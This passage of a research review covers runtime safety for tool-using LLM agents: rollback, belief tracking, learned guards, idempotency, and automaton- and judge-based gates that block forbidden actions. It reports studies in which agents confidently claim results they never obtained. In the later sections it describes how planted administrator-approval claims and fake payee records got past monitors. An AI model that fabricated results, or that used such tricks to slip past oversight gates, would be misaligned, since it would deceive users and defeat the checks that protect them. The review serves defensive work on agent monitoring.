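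Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at 66 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. They labelled 56 as containing a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true, which makes an error possible but doesn't mean one occurred. The evidence on the whole problem is thin, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only these two studies of it.

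Both groups shortened the gap. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into single tools, which cut the average delay from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Jiang and colleagues checked the page again immediately before each action, which cut the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. If a price changes at random about once a minute, the chance that it changes within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 8% for a gap of five seconds and 0.17% for a tenth of a second. An attacker who controls the page can choose when the price changes, although Jiang and colleagues consider the remaining gap hard to exploit. They cannot close it completely, because an outside program has no standard way to pause a web page.

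Shields have the same problem. A shield that reads the state and then approves an action approves the pair (s_c, a), but the pair that takes effect is (s_u, a). Operating systems avoid such errors by making the check and the action a single operation. A ticket service could do the same by accepting a maximum price with the order, but only its owner can add that feature.

### Saving and restoring the state

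Losing the reset button would matter less if users could undo an agent's mistakes. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that saves the state of an agent's surroundings and returns to it on request. In its example, an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changes in place. If the database were restored too, the agent's context window would still contain a record of edits that no longer exist. Planarian therefore deals with local state, remote state and context together.

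Locally, the agent's commands run inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the container, and saves the files and the memory of running programs. To keep this fast, it stores only what has changed since the last save.

Planarian cannot freeze a remote service, so it prepares to reverse the agent's changes. All calls to the service go through a proxy. For each change, the proxy records an operation that undoes it, called a *compensating action*. For a database, the proxy turns one change into three statements that succeed or fail together. The first saves the old data, the second makes the change, and the third records which rows it affected. To restore an earlier state, Planarian applies the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the container.

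The harness leaves the context unchanged and adds a note describing the restored state and what happened after it last time, so the agent can learn from the failed attempt. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that recovery must also restore the context and memory from which the model will act. Which approach is better depends on the cause of the mistake. Keeping the context helps an agent that made a wrong choice and needs to know about it, but if the mistake came from a malicious instruction in a web page the agent had read, that instruction stays in the context too.

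Saving after every tool call added 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 software configuration tasks. Making a full copy each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian also had to undo remote changes, saving added 3%. Guo and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded tool calls, so the figures show that saving adds little time, but not that anyone would notice a mistake in time to undo it. Guo and colleagues also let an agent return to earlier points in video games. It scored 15 times as high as an agent without this ability in Mario and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Games are a favourable case for undoing actions because nobody outside the game reacts to a move before the player takes it back.

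The prototype can undo remote changes only in SQL databases, and it refuses any call that it cannot reverse. Lyu and colleagues also register an undo operation for each tool where one exists, but they list external email and payments among the actions that have none. Their system holds such an action until every agent ahead in the order has finished. *Atomix* (2026) similarly delays irreversible effects until earlier conflicting work is complete. These delays prevent some mistakes, but a message still cannot be recalled once it has been sent.

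Guo and colleagues also assume that no other user affects the data the agent can read or change. Suppose the agent changes a price from $10 to $12 and a colleague then corrects it to $15. A rollback that restores the old value would set the price to $10 and erase the colleague's correction. If a customer had bought the item at $12, the rollback would not cancel the sale.

### The boundary argument

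These difficulties suggest a general argument against using external systems as the state:

1. A state is Markov only if nothing outside it influences what follows.
2. An agent's tools reach outside any boundary that an engineer draws around the state.
3. The people and systems they reach can act on what is inside the boundary.
4. The engineer must therefore extend the boundary to include them, after which the second step applies again.

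An agent might manage a table of orders and write to suppliers. A supplier that receives an email may change an order a week later, so predicting the table requires knowing what the supplier has received. The supplier's decision also depends on its own stock and its other customers. A state that included everything needed to predict the table would cover a large part of the economy, and nobody can write down a state that large.

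The first premise is too strong. The three states of the original backup example were Markov even though backups failed for reasons outside them, and they stopped being Markov only because of the full disk. An outside influence leaves the state Markov if its probabilities, given the current state and action, do not depend on earlier events. The supplier is a problem because an earlier email changes what the supplier does later.

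The third premise also fails for some effects. A stranger who receives a customer's record may never do anything that affects the company's database. A state that omits the stranger is then still enough to predict the database, but not to tell whether the agent disclosed the record. The argument is therefore strongest for effects that later influence the systems in the state. Omitting other effects leaves the predictive state intact but can make the monitor state incomplete.

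An engineer can make the second premise false by restricting the agent's permissions. In the CRM benchmark, no tool reaches beyond the synthetic records, the simulated user and the harness, so the boundary stops there. A container without network access and a database that nobody else uses have the same effect. The tenant assumption in Planarian is a version of this *isolation*, and the state is definable as long as that assumption holds.

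Isolation has to work in both directions. Blocking outside influences keeps the predictions correct, and blocking outgoing effects confines any harm to systems the state includes. An agent that reads live prices but cannot send anything has only the second protection. Someone also has to verify the isolation, because a state defined for a sealed network omits the outside companies that an agent can reach if the network turns out to be open, as it did in the Anthropic incidents.

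Complete isolation would prevent many agents from doing their jobs, since an agent that cannot send anything cannot answer a customer. A compromise is to let the agent work on a private copy of the data and put its outgoing messages in a queue for a person to release. Until the messages are released, the state consists of the copy and the queue, and an engineer can read and reset both. Some database services, such as Dolt and Neon, offer such copies. Lyu and colleagues point out that there is often no way to copy a running cluster or a third-party service, in which case the agent's changes take effect as soon as it makes them.

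## Side effects that the agent does not observe

An engineer can hold outgoing messages in a queue and read them before they are sent, but many tool calls also cause changes that do not appear in any reply or log. Someone then has to estimate the state, and how they do so depends on who lacks the information and whether it exists yet.

Agents often lack information they need about the state of their environment. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed agent runs from five benchmarks. In one benchmark, a tool returned only part of a patient's medical record by default, and agents that did not know this acted on the incomplete history. In a file-system benchmark, agents lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong place, which caused 23% of the failures with GPT-4.1 and 29% with GPT-4.1 mini. Small changes to the tools' replies can address both errors.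 A reply can include the number of missing records, or the name of the new folder after each move. With GPT-4.1, changes of this kind cut failures to find the needed medical data from ten to none, though Song and colleagues tested the changes on the same tasks they had used to design them.

Tools frequently omit such notices. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh and Gopalan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools and found 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information or functionality was missing, and neither the agent nor the user was told. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) concludes that the visibility of a fault matters more than its type. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs in which tools failed ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data on first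 reading.

In other cases, the person or program enforcing a rule lacks information about the side effects. A shield that receives only the command "run this script" cannot determine what the script will do, although tracing the script's system calls can reveal some of it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs, including security flaws in code that passed its tests. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure-Transparent Agents* that an agent can report success without evidence after a required tool has failed, so asking the agent what happened is not reliable.

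Some side effects happen later, so nobody can observe them when the agent acts. Suppose a backup service deletes copies after 30 days. An agent confirms that a copy exists and deletes the original. Every check passes that day, but the file is lost a month later. An engineer who knows that copies expire can handle this by including the number of days left in the state, much as Alshiekh and colleagues added a counter for the water valve. An engineer who doesn't know this would have no reason to include it.

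### Estimating whether the backup worked

Suppose the agent in the original backup example can no longer see whether the file has a copy and, like the robot on its row of squares, has to rely on a belief. It tries once to back up the file, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and then runs a status check. If a copy exists, the check always returns "ok". If not, it returns "ok" with probability 0.2 and "missing" otherwise.

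The backup makes the belief 0.9 for "copy exists" and 0.1 for "no copy". Each reply then reweights both numbers by how likely it is in that state:

| Evidence | Weight of "copy exists" | Weight of "no copy" | Probability that deleting loses the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, no check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One "ok" | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.02 ÷ 0.92 = 0.022 |
| Two independent "ok" replies | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.004 ÷ 0.904 = 0.004 |

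A reply of "missing" would prove that no copy exists, since the check never returns "missing" when there is one. The agent would then back up again. An engineer can write a rule over the agent's belief, such as "delete only if the risk of loss is below 1%". This rule forbids deletion after one "ok" and permits it after two.

Now suppose the second check rereads a cached answer instead of looking for the copy. It returns "ok" whether or not a copy exists, so it multiplies both weights by 1 and the risk stays at 0.022. An agent that treats the checks as independent calculates 0.004, about a fifth of the true risk, and deletes the file, which breaks the 1% rule.

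The arithmetic was correct, but the state left out the cached answer. When there is no copy, the next check returns "ok" 20% of the time if the cache is empty and every time if "ok" is cached. Adding the cached answer to the state restores the Markov property, as adding the full disk did earlier. The cached answer matters only for estimating the risk beforehand. It does not affect whether the file is lost, so an auditor who can try to open the copy does not need it.

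A belief also depends on whose observations it uses. If the agent opens the copy and finds it unreadable, but the shield receives only one "ok", the shield still calculates a risk of 0.022 for a deletion that is certain to lose the file. The shield and the agent therefore need to share observations, and a shield that relies on the agent's reports has to allow for false ones.

Even a well-founded doubt helps only if it changes what the agent does. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that were warned that a tool's figure was suspect. Their stated confidence fell, but they reported the figure anyway in 64.4% of those runs. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

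### Calculating the belief outside the model

A language model does not normally carry out this calculation, and it may respond differently to transcripts that justify the same belief but differ in wording. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, move the calculation to a separate program that stores the transition and observation probabilities and updates the belief after every step. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities, not the transcript. The paper proves that the beliefs and actions then form a Markov chain. An operator can also read the belief before each action, which is difficult when it is only implicit in a model.

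They tested this on a standard problem in which a player must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Listening loses the player 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the wrong one loses 100. After the player listens once, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If the player listens twice and the results agree, the probability of choosing correctly rises to 0.97 and the average to about 6.7 points, so it is better to listen again.

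GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40 games when it was given the calculated belief. When it was given only the latest observation, it opened a door immediately and chose correctly in 32. It also chose correctly in 32 when it kept a description of its beliefs in its own words, which suggests that the improvement came from having numbers.

The evidence is weaker than those totals imply. The 95% intervals for the average scores overlap, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same belief-based setup again, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84%, close to the alternatives' 80%. In a larger test, an agent attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, which gives 64 hidden states. The methods' scores did not clearly differ. The abstract describes six comparison methods, ten variations of the design and a repeat with an open-weights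 model, but the budget covered only two comparison methods, three variations and no repeat.

Neither test involved tracking a side effect. The hidden state never changes in the network simulation, and in the tiger game it changes only when the player opens a door, which ends the game. The tests therefore measured whether an agent can find out fixed facts, which is easier than working out what its own actions have changed.

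*NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) avoids supplying probabilities. Its agent keeps a graph of facts about objects and their relations, adding facts after each observation and removing outdated ones. The agent can add new objects as it encounters them, so the designer doesn't have to list every possible state in advance. But the agent would record a misleading "ok" as the fact that a copy exists, and the graph would not include the 2.2% risk.

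### Learning a guard from outcomes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, also model the agent as a POMDP, but they train a guard to recognise danger instead of calculating a belief. The engineer defines a *failure set* of world states, such as bank balances below the user's monthly cost of living. A margin function ℓ measures how far a state s is from this set and is negative inside it. At run time the guard does not receive s, only an encoding z of recent observations and actions, which can cover the whole context window. The guard learns to estimate

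V(z) = max over policies of [min over future times t of ℓ(sₜ)].

This value is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failure from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The guard estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the guard allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from a recovery policy learned in the same training. This kind of guard is called a *safety filter*, and it works like a post-posed shield except that it relies on a trained estimate instead of an exact calculation.

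In a driving simulation, the guard read text descriptions of the car's position and the obstacles. It brought the car safely to the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a guard that received the true state. GPT-5, without training for the task and on its lowest reasoning setting, succeeded in 39.5%. In a shopping simulation, the guard had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without such training, so this test gives little reason to prefer the guard.

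In the driving experiments, Pandya and colleagues trained another guard that ignored delayed effects. It predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, and they paired it with a good recovery policy. Safe arrivals hardly increased, because by the time a crash was one step away, it was often too late to avoid it.

The guard's estimates were too optimistic, and it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. Training also requires a simulator that reliably reports whether harm has occurred, so the trainer has to be able to observe effects that the agent can't. Detecting harm is easy with a simulated car and much harder with a leaked document. The safety rule is also fixed at training time.

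Pandya and colleagues treat each z as corresponding to a single world state to simplify their formulas, though they acknowledge in a footnote that several may fit. After one "ok" in the backup example, the single best estimate is that a copy exists, so deletion looks entirely safe. In the footnote, they give a stricter condition, which requires every state compatible with z to be outside the failure set.

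### When the reply is lost

An agent sends a payment request, which times out. The server may have made the payment but failed to deliver its reply, or it may never have received the request. Sending the request again charges the customer twice if the first payment went through, while doing nothing leaves the bill unpaid if it didn't.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states this as a general condition. If two histories look identical to the agent and no single action is safe after both, the agent cannot guarantee a safe next step, although a more capable model may guess better. The condition is fairly strict, since it no longer holds if the payment service offers a status query or the agent may ask a person. Asking is then safe after both histories.

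The service's owner can remove the ambiguity by letting the agent find out what happened, or by making the same action safe in both cases. An *idempotency key* makes it safe to retry a payment. The agent sends this identifier with every attempt at the same payment, so that the service carries it out at most once. The agent can then retry without estimating the hidden state, which here is whether the first attempt worked.

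Wang tested such changes by varying the interface while keeping the tasks, services, faults and models the same. The tests used Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced 2,385 results. When an action took effect but the reply was lost, an interface with protections such as idempotency keys lowered the rate of duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. When data or permissions changed before the agent acted, stronger protections lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 50.0 points. Letting the agent verify the outcome reduced the rate of false final claims by 27.8 points overall, but not at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously.

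Wang caused the faults deliberately, so these figures show how well the protections work once a fault occurs, not how often faults occur. Most of the services were also synthetic. In a repeat with a persistent SQLite database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones produced none.

Checking before retrying can go wrong if an effect takes time to appear. Many online services keep several copies of their data, and a read immediately after a change may return the old value. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) therefore uses a verifier that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". After an ambiguous reply, the program waits, runs the verifier, and repeats the action only if the result is "false". It also sends an idempotency key, which prevents a duplicate if the verifier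 read an old value and wrongly returned "false".

Mansoor and colleagues compared this with plain retrying in 300 simulated runs and found that it led to far fewer duplicate actions and a similar rate of task success. But an engineer had to define success separately for each task, and the verifier can catch only the errors that this definition covers. For an invoice, checking that a row exists is not enough, because a partly completed action can leave a row without the right amount.

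### Hidden states that nobody listed

These studies all use a known environment. The researchers had built it or adopted a standard one, so they could list the hidden states, or at least simulate them and tell when harm had occurred. The main objection to using a POMDP in open deployment is that an agent with a browser does not come with a list of hidden states or the probabilities needed to update a belief over them.

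More data cannot correct a model that omits a state, because each update multiplies the state's old probability by a number, and a probability of zero stays at zero. An agent whose model contains only a sealed test network will never conclude that it is on the open internet, whatever it observes. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

Their program flags any observation that its model considers impossible, which can expose a missing state. This check would not have exposed the cache, because two "ok" replies in a row have a probability of 0.904 in the model without a cache.

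One response is to include doubts about the model in the hidden state. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that repeat checks only reread the cache. After two "ok" replies, the weight of "no copy" is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.012, which gives a risk of 0.012 ÷ 0.912, or 0.013. Further checks never bring the risk below 0.011, because they add no information if they only reread the cache. The 1% rule now correctly stops the agent from deleting the file however many times it repeats the check, but only because the engineer thought of the cache.

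### Worst-case models

An absolute ban needs no probabilities here either, only a list of what is possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields on the *belief support*, the set of states that have not been ruled out. The shield updates this set using a list of possible transitions and observations, and permits an action only if the agent can still be sure of avoiding harm afterwards, whichever state in the set is the true one. If a rule only forbids bad states, the list must include every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that never do.

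The agent needs the shield here because it can know which states are possible without knowing where an action will lead. In these experiments, agents that received the belief support but had no shield still made unsafe choices.

A worst-case model can also be much coarser than the real system. A backup may fail because of a full disk, a network error or an expired password, but a rule about deletion depends only on whether a usable copy exists. The engineer can merge all these failures into a single "no copy" state, as long as the model includes every transition that leads to that state.

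In the backup example, this approach is safe but very strict. An "ok" is possible without a copy, so both states remain possible after any number of "ok" replies, and the shield never permits deletion. The cache no longer matters, because the shield doesn't count repeated replies as evidence. For the shield to permit deletion, the agent needs an observation that is impossible without a usable copy. For instance, it could restore the file from the copy and compare it with the original.

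If some risk is acceptable, rough upper bounds on the probabilities can be enough. Suppose the engineer knows only that backups fail at most 20% of the time and that the check misses a failure at most 30% of the time. After one "ok", the risk that the backup failed is at most 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or 7.0%. After an "ok" from each of two independent checks, it is at most 0.018 ÷ 0.818, or 2.2%. A 5% limit on risk would permit deletion after the two checks. If the engineer can't establish that the checks are independent, the bound stays at 7.0% and the limit forbids deletion.

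The coarse approach therefore works when a rule depends on a few hidden facts and the engineer can list every way they might change. For an absolute rule, the agent also needs either an observation that settles those facts or an action that is safe whatever they are. For example, retrying a payment with an idempotency key is safe whether or not the first attempt succeeded. The approach does not work for a rule that a confidential file must never cause harm if the agent can send the file to a stranger, because the engineer cannot list everything the stranger might do with it and the agent may never find out what they did. A rule against sending the file at all is much easier to enforce, since it depends only on what the agent sends and to whom.

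## The full history as the state, and rules written over it

A rule against sending a file to outsiders concerns the agent's own actions, which the transcript contains. The transcript is also trivially Markov because it is the full history.

The full history is still useless for estimating probabilities or listing states. It grows at every step, so it never repeats within a run, and it rarely matches the history of another run. If each step has 50 equally likely continuations, a log of 1,000 runs contains on average 20 that begin with a given first step, 0.4 that begin with a given first two steps, and 0.008 that begin with a given first three. To estimate how often an action goes wrong after a particular history, an engineer needs many runs with that history, and by the second step the log often has none.

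An engineer can still write rules over the transcript, because checking a rule usually requires very little of it.

### Small summaries of long histories

Take the rule "send nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file", and assume that someone has labelled the confidential files. To check it, a program has to remember only whether the agent has read such a file. An *automaton*, a machine that moves between states as it reads events one at a time, can do this with two states:

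| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends something outside | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential read | Move to "confidential file read" | Allowed | No change |
| Confidential file read | No change | Violation | No change |

Suppose an agent emails a customer, reads a salary file, and emails the customer again. Only the second email breaks the rule, even if both have the same wording.

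The automaton sorts all histories that have not yet broken the rule into two groups, however many histories are possible. Two histories can share a state if exactly the same continuations would break the rule after each, regardless of how likely those continuations are.

This works because a violation of the rule is final. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses Alpern and Schneider's 1987 definition of a safety property. A *prefix* is the part of a trace up to some point, and it is *bad* if no continuation can make the whole trace comply. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. For the email rule, the shortest bad prefix ends with the forbidden email, since nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties.

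Some safety properties need more memory. To enforce "never pay the same invoice twice", a program has to store the number of every invoice the agent has paid. That list keeps growing, but it is far shorter than the transcript and easy to check.

### Tracking a rule without predicting the agent

The two-state automaton is a monitor state. It is enough to determine whether the agent has broken the rule and whether a proposed action would break it, but it is not a predictive state.

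Suppose two agents have both read the salary file. One has to save a summary in an internal folder, and the other has to answer a supplier. The first then emails an outsider in 1% of runs and the second in 60%. The automaton doesn't record the task, so it is in the same state for both. An engineer who estimated its transition probabilities from logs with equal numbers of each task would put the chance of such an email at 30.5%, which is wrong for both agents.

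A gate that blocks forbidden actions can enforce rules about the agent's own actions without a transition function. The shield for the water tank had to predict what would follow from opening the valve, because water keeps flowing in for three seconds whatever the shield does next. But an email leaves only if the agent sends it, so a gate can wait until the agent proposes to send it and then refuse. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking can never break a rule that the agent has not already broken.

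Such rules cover actions but not their consequences. For example, "Never delete a file without first confirming that a copy exists" is a rule over the trace. An agent can obey it and still lose the file if the backup service deletes the copy a month later.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray works through the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies:

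- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never transfer more than a fixed cap to any one recipient in a day.
- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

P3 needs one yes-or-no flag, while P2 needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock to supply the date. If the cap is $500 and the landlord has already received $400 today, the gate blocks a $150 transfer and allows an $80 one. P1 is different because someone or something has to judge whether a text contains personal data.

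Before each action takes effect, Ray's gate allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Its inputs are the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. The gate is *sound* if it never lets a bad prefix through, and *transparent* if it never alters a run that would have complied anyway.

Ray's main theorem assumes that the answers to the questions are always correct and that the policy permits at least one trace. A gate can then be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which prefixes are still good. To prove that these conditions are sufficient, Ray constructs a gate that tracks the policy's automaton and blocks any action that would lead to a violation. To see why the policy must be a safety property, suppose it forbids some endless trace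 even though every finite prefix of that trace could still lead to a compliant run. A transparent gate has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden trace.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a policy of this kind. No prefix is bad, because the confirmation might still come however long the wait after a payment. The gate has to allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, but blocking it interferes with any run in which the confirmation would have followed.

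A monitor from older theory, called an *edit automaton*, gets around this by holding the payment back until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the payment can be delayed. If the agent can confirm a payment only after the bank has processed it, holding the payment back prevents both the payment and the confirmation.

An engineer can often replace the policy with a similar safety property, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A deadline measured in the agent's own actions also works, because the gate can refuse everything except the confirmation once the limit is near. The agent may then stop without confirming, but it cannot do anything else until it confirms. A deadline measured in hours is harder to enforce, because a monitor can detect that it has passed but cannot prevent it from passing by blocking actions.

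Ray also asks whether a program can check in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything, which is a basic test for mistakes in the rules. If the rules can use two counters, raising and lowering them and testing them for zero, no program can answer this in every case, because such rules can imitate any computation. A program can always answer it for a restricted class of rules, in which counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. P2 and P3 belong to this class.

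### Ordering rules for customer service agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a gate that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. In one example, from tau-bench, a user asked to return a camera and gave an order number. DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges compliance with written policies, let the agent look up the order and disclose its details without identifying the user. Agent-C's rule for this lookup requires that an earlier call identified the user and that the order belongs to that user.

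Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the trace is a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

The trace doesn't always contain the facts needed to check a rule. One policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, and the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid. Agent-C therefore queries the shop's records during the check. The monitor state then includes part of an external system, which brings back the problem that records can change between the check and the action. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes these records.

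Agent-C raised conformance with the policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Conformance reached 100% mostly because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the encoded rules. This result does not show that the encoding captured everything in the written policy. For rules that require a later call, the guarantee covers only runs that end properly. If the agent stops before making that call, Agent-C can only mark the run as an error.

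### Rules that depend on what a text means

For P1, the gate must use a *judge*, usually a language model, that scores how likely an action is to break the policy. The gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. Ray shows that the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless emails, and that no combination of rules using the same information can improve on it.

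Small error rates add up over a run. If the judge misses 5% of violations, its errors are independent, and an agent proposes 20 forbidden emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

An engineer can set the threshold from examples of known violations. To limit misses to 5% with n examples, Ray's method takes 5% of n + 1, rounds down to a whole number k, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. With fewer than 19 examples, k is zero and the gate has to block everything.

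This happened in Ray's test, which used 97 legitimate requests and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The test used half the attack goals to set the threshold. At a 5% limit, the gate blocked everything, whichever of the 23 judges it used. At 10%, a gate with the model Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. The judges read only short instructions, without tool calls or history, so these rates are a poor guide to how a gate would perform in use.

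History can help a judge considerably. Ray constructed 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same texts. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's reply, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that sees only the call must score both cases the same. When the prompt identified the sources, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

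Attackers can also mislead the judge. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text that the judges read, without changing the underlying request. At a fixed threshold, the claim clearly raised the miss rate for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. It cannot affect P2 or P3, because a running total and a flag do not depend on a judge.

### What the agent does after a block

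With an imperfect judge, choosing when to block does require a prediction. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until blocked. One then stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Logs from unguarded runs look the same for both, so nobody can use them to work out how much blocking each system needs.

Another of Ray's examples illustrates this with numbers. An agent's first proposal gets a high score with probability 0.4 and a low score otherwise. A high-scoring first proposal is a violation 80% of the time, and a low-scoring one 20% of the time. If the gate allows the proposal, the run ends. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same low score. But this second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low.

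The current score is therefore not Markov. Ray calculates how many compliant proposals each gate would block per run if the total risk of a violation is capped at 5%. The average is 0.551 for a gate that stores the first score, 0.863 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with fixed score thresholds. Ray's general method for finding the best gate needs a belief over the environment, the agent's memory and the policy's state. This belief is a predictive state, and someone has to supply the model used to compute it.

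Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate, for 949 episodes each:

| Judge in the gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The fall from 45 to 30 with the larger judge was not statistically significant across the task groups. The two gates also used different thresholds, so the table does not show which model is the better judge.

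In a separate rerun of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of these successes may be due to random variation, because 45 attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent in the first run of these episodes and 38 in the second.

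In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested seven models on workflows with required steps and found that the response to a violation also affected the agents' behaviour. When the gate blocked a call with a warning but let the agent repeat it, compliance improved for five models. When the gate ended the run after repeated violations, four models had their worst compliance of the three settings, because the agents had no chance to recover. The gate checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends, when it can score a violation but not prevent it.

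A gate can also leave an agent unable to finish its task. Under the email rule, an agent that reads the salary file before answering the supplier can no longer answer, although it could have done both jobs in the other order. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. A verifier checks every path through the plan against the rules, and a monitor still checks each call during the run. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another route. In 207 tasks with four models, the agents never broke the encoded rules and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative.

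The plan provides some of the foresight that an automaton lacks, and it requires a partial model of the tools. For each tool, an engineer has to check a contract that specifies what the tool requires and what it may return. If a tool's reply breaks its contract, the system aborts the run because the plan's verification no longer applies.

### Events missing from the logs

An automaton can track only the events in its input. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by running MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and STAC. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks in which individually harmless tool calls add up to harm. MonPoly checked five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information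 out.

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of that model's harmless runs, which is too many for a gate that blocks automatically.

Most of these results do not depend on history. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks did. Without approvals, the rule "no deletion without approval" means the same as "no deletion". Better logging would not add approvals to AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything the agent proposes afterward. In tau-bench, the user takes part throughout, and in 52.5% of 1,980 runs the user gave permission before the agent changed any data.

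The attack logs also lacked timestamps and structured records of how each call changed the state, so they could not be used to test a rule such as "export data only if the user consented in the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs to show that the monitor would accept an export 12 hours after consent and flag one 48 hours after.

Where the logs contained relevant history, using it reduced false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against any unapproved transfer flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless runs. A rule that covered only transfers to payees who had not appeared earlier in the account data flagged 70% of the attacks and 24% of the harmless runs. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but pooling the runs of all available models confirmed the reduction in false alarms.

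The monitor state for this rule is a list of known payees, which the monitor builds from text in the trace. An attacker who can add text to the trace can therefore add a payee. One planted line in the format of an account record cleared 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the name came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the planted lines they tried and left the detection and false alarm rates unchanged. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past this check.

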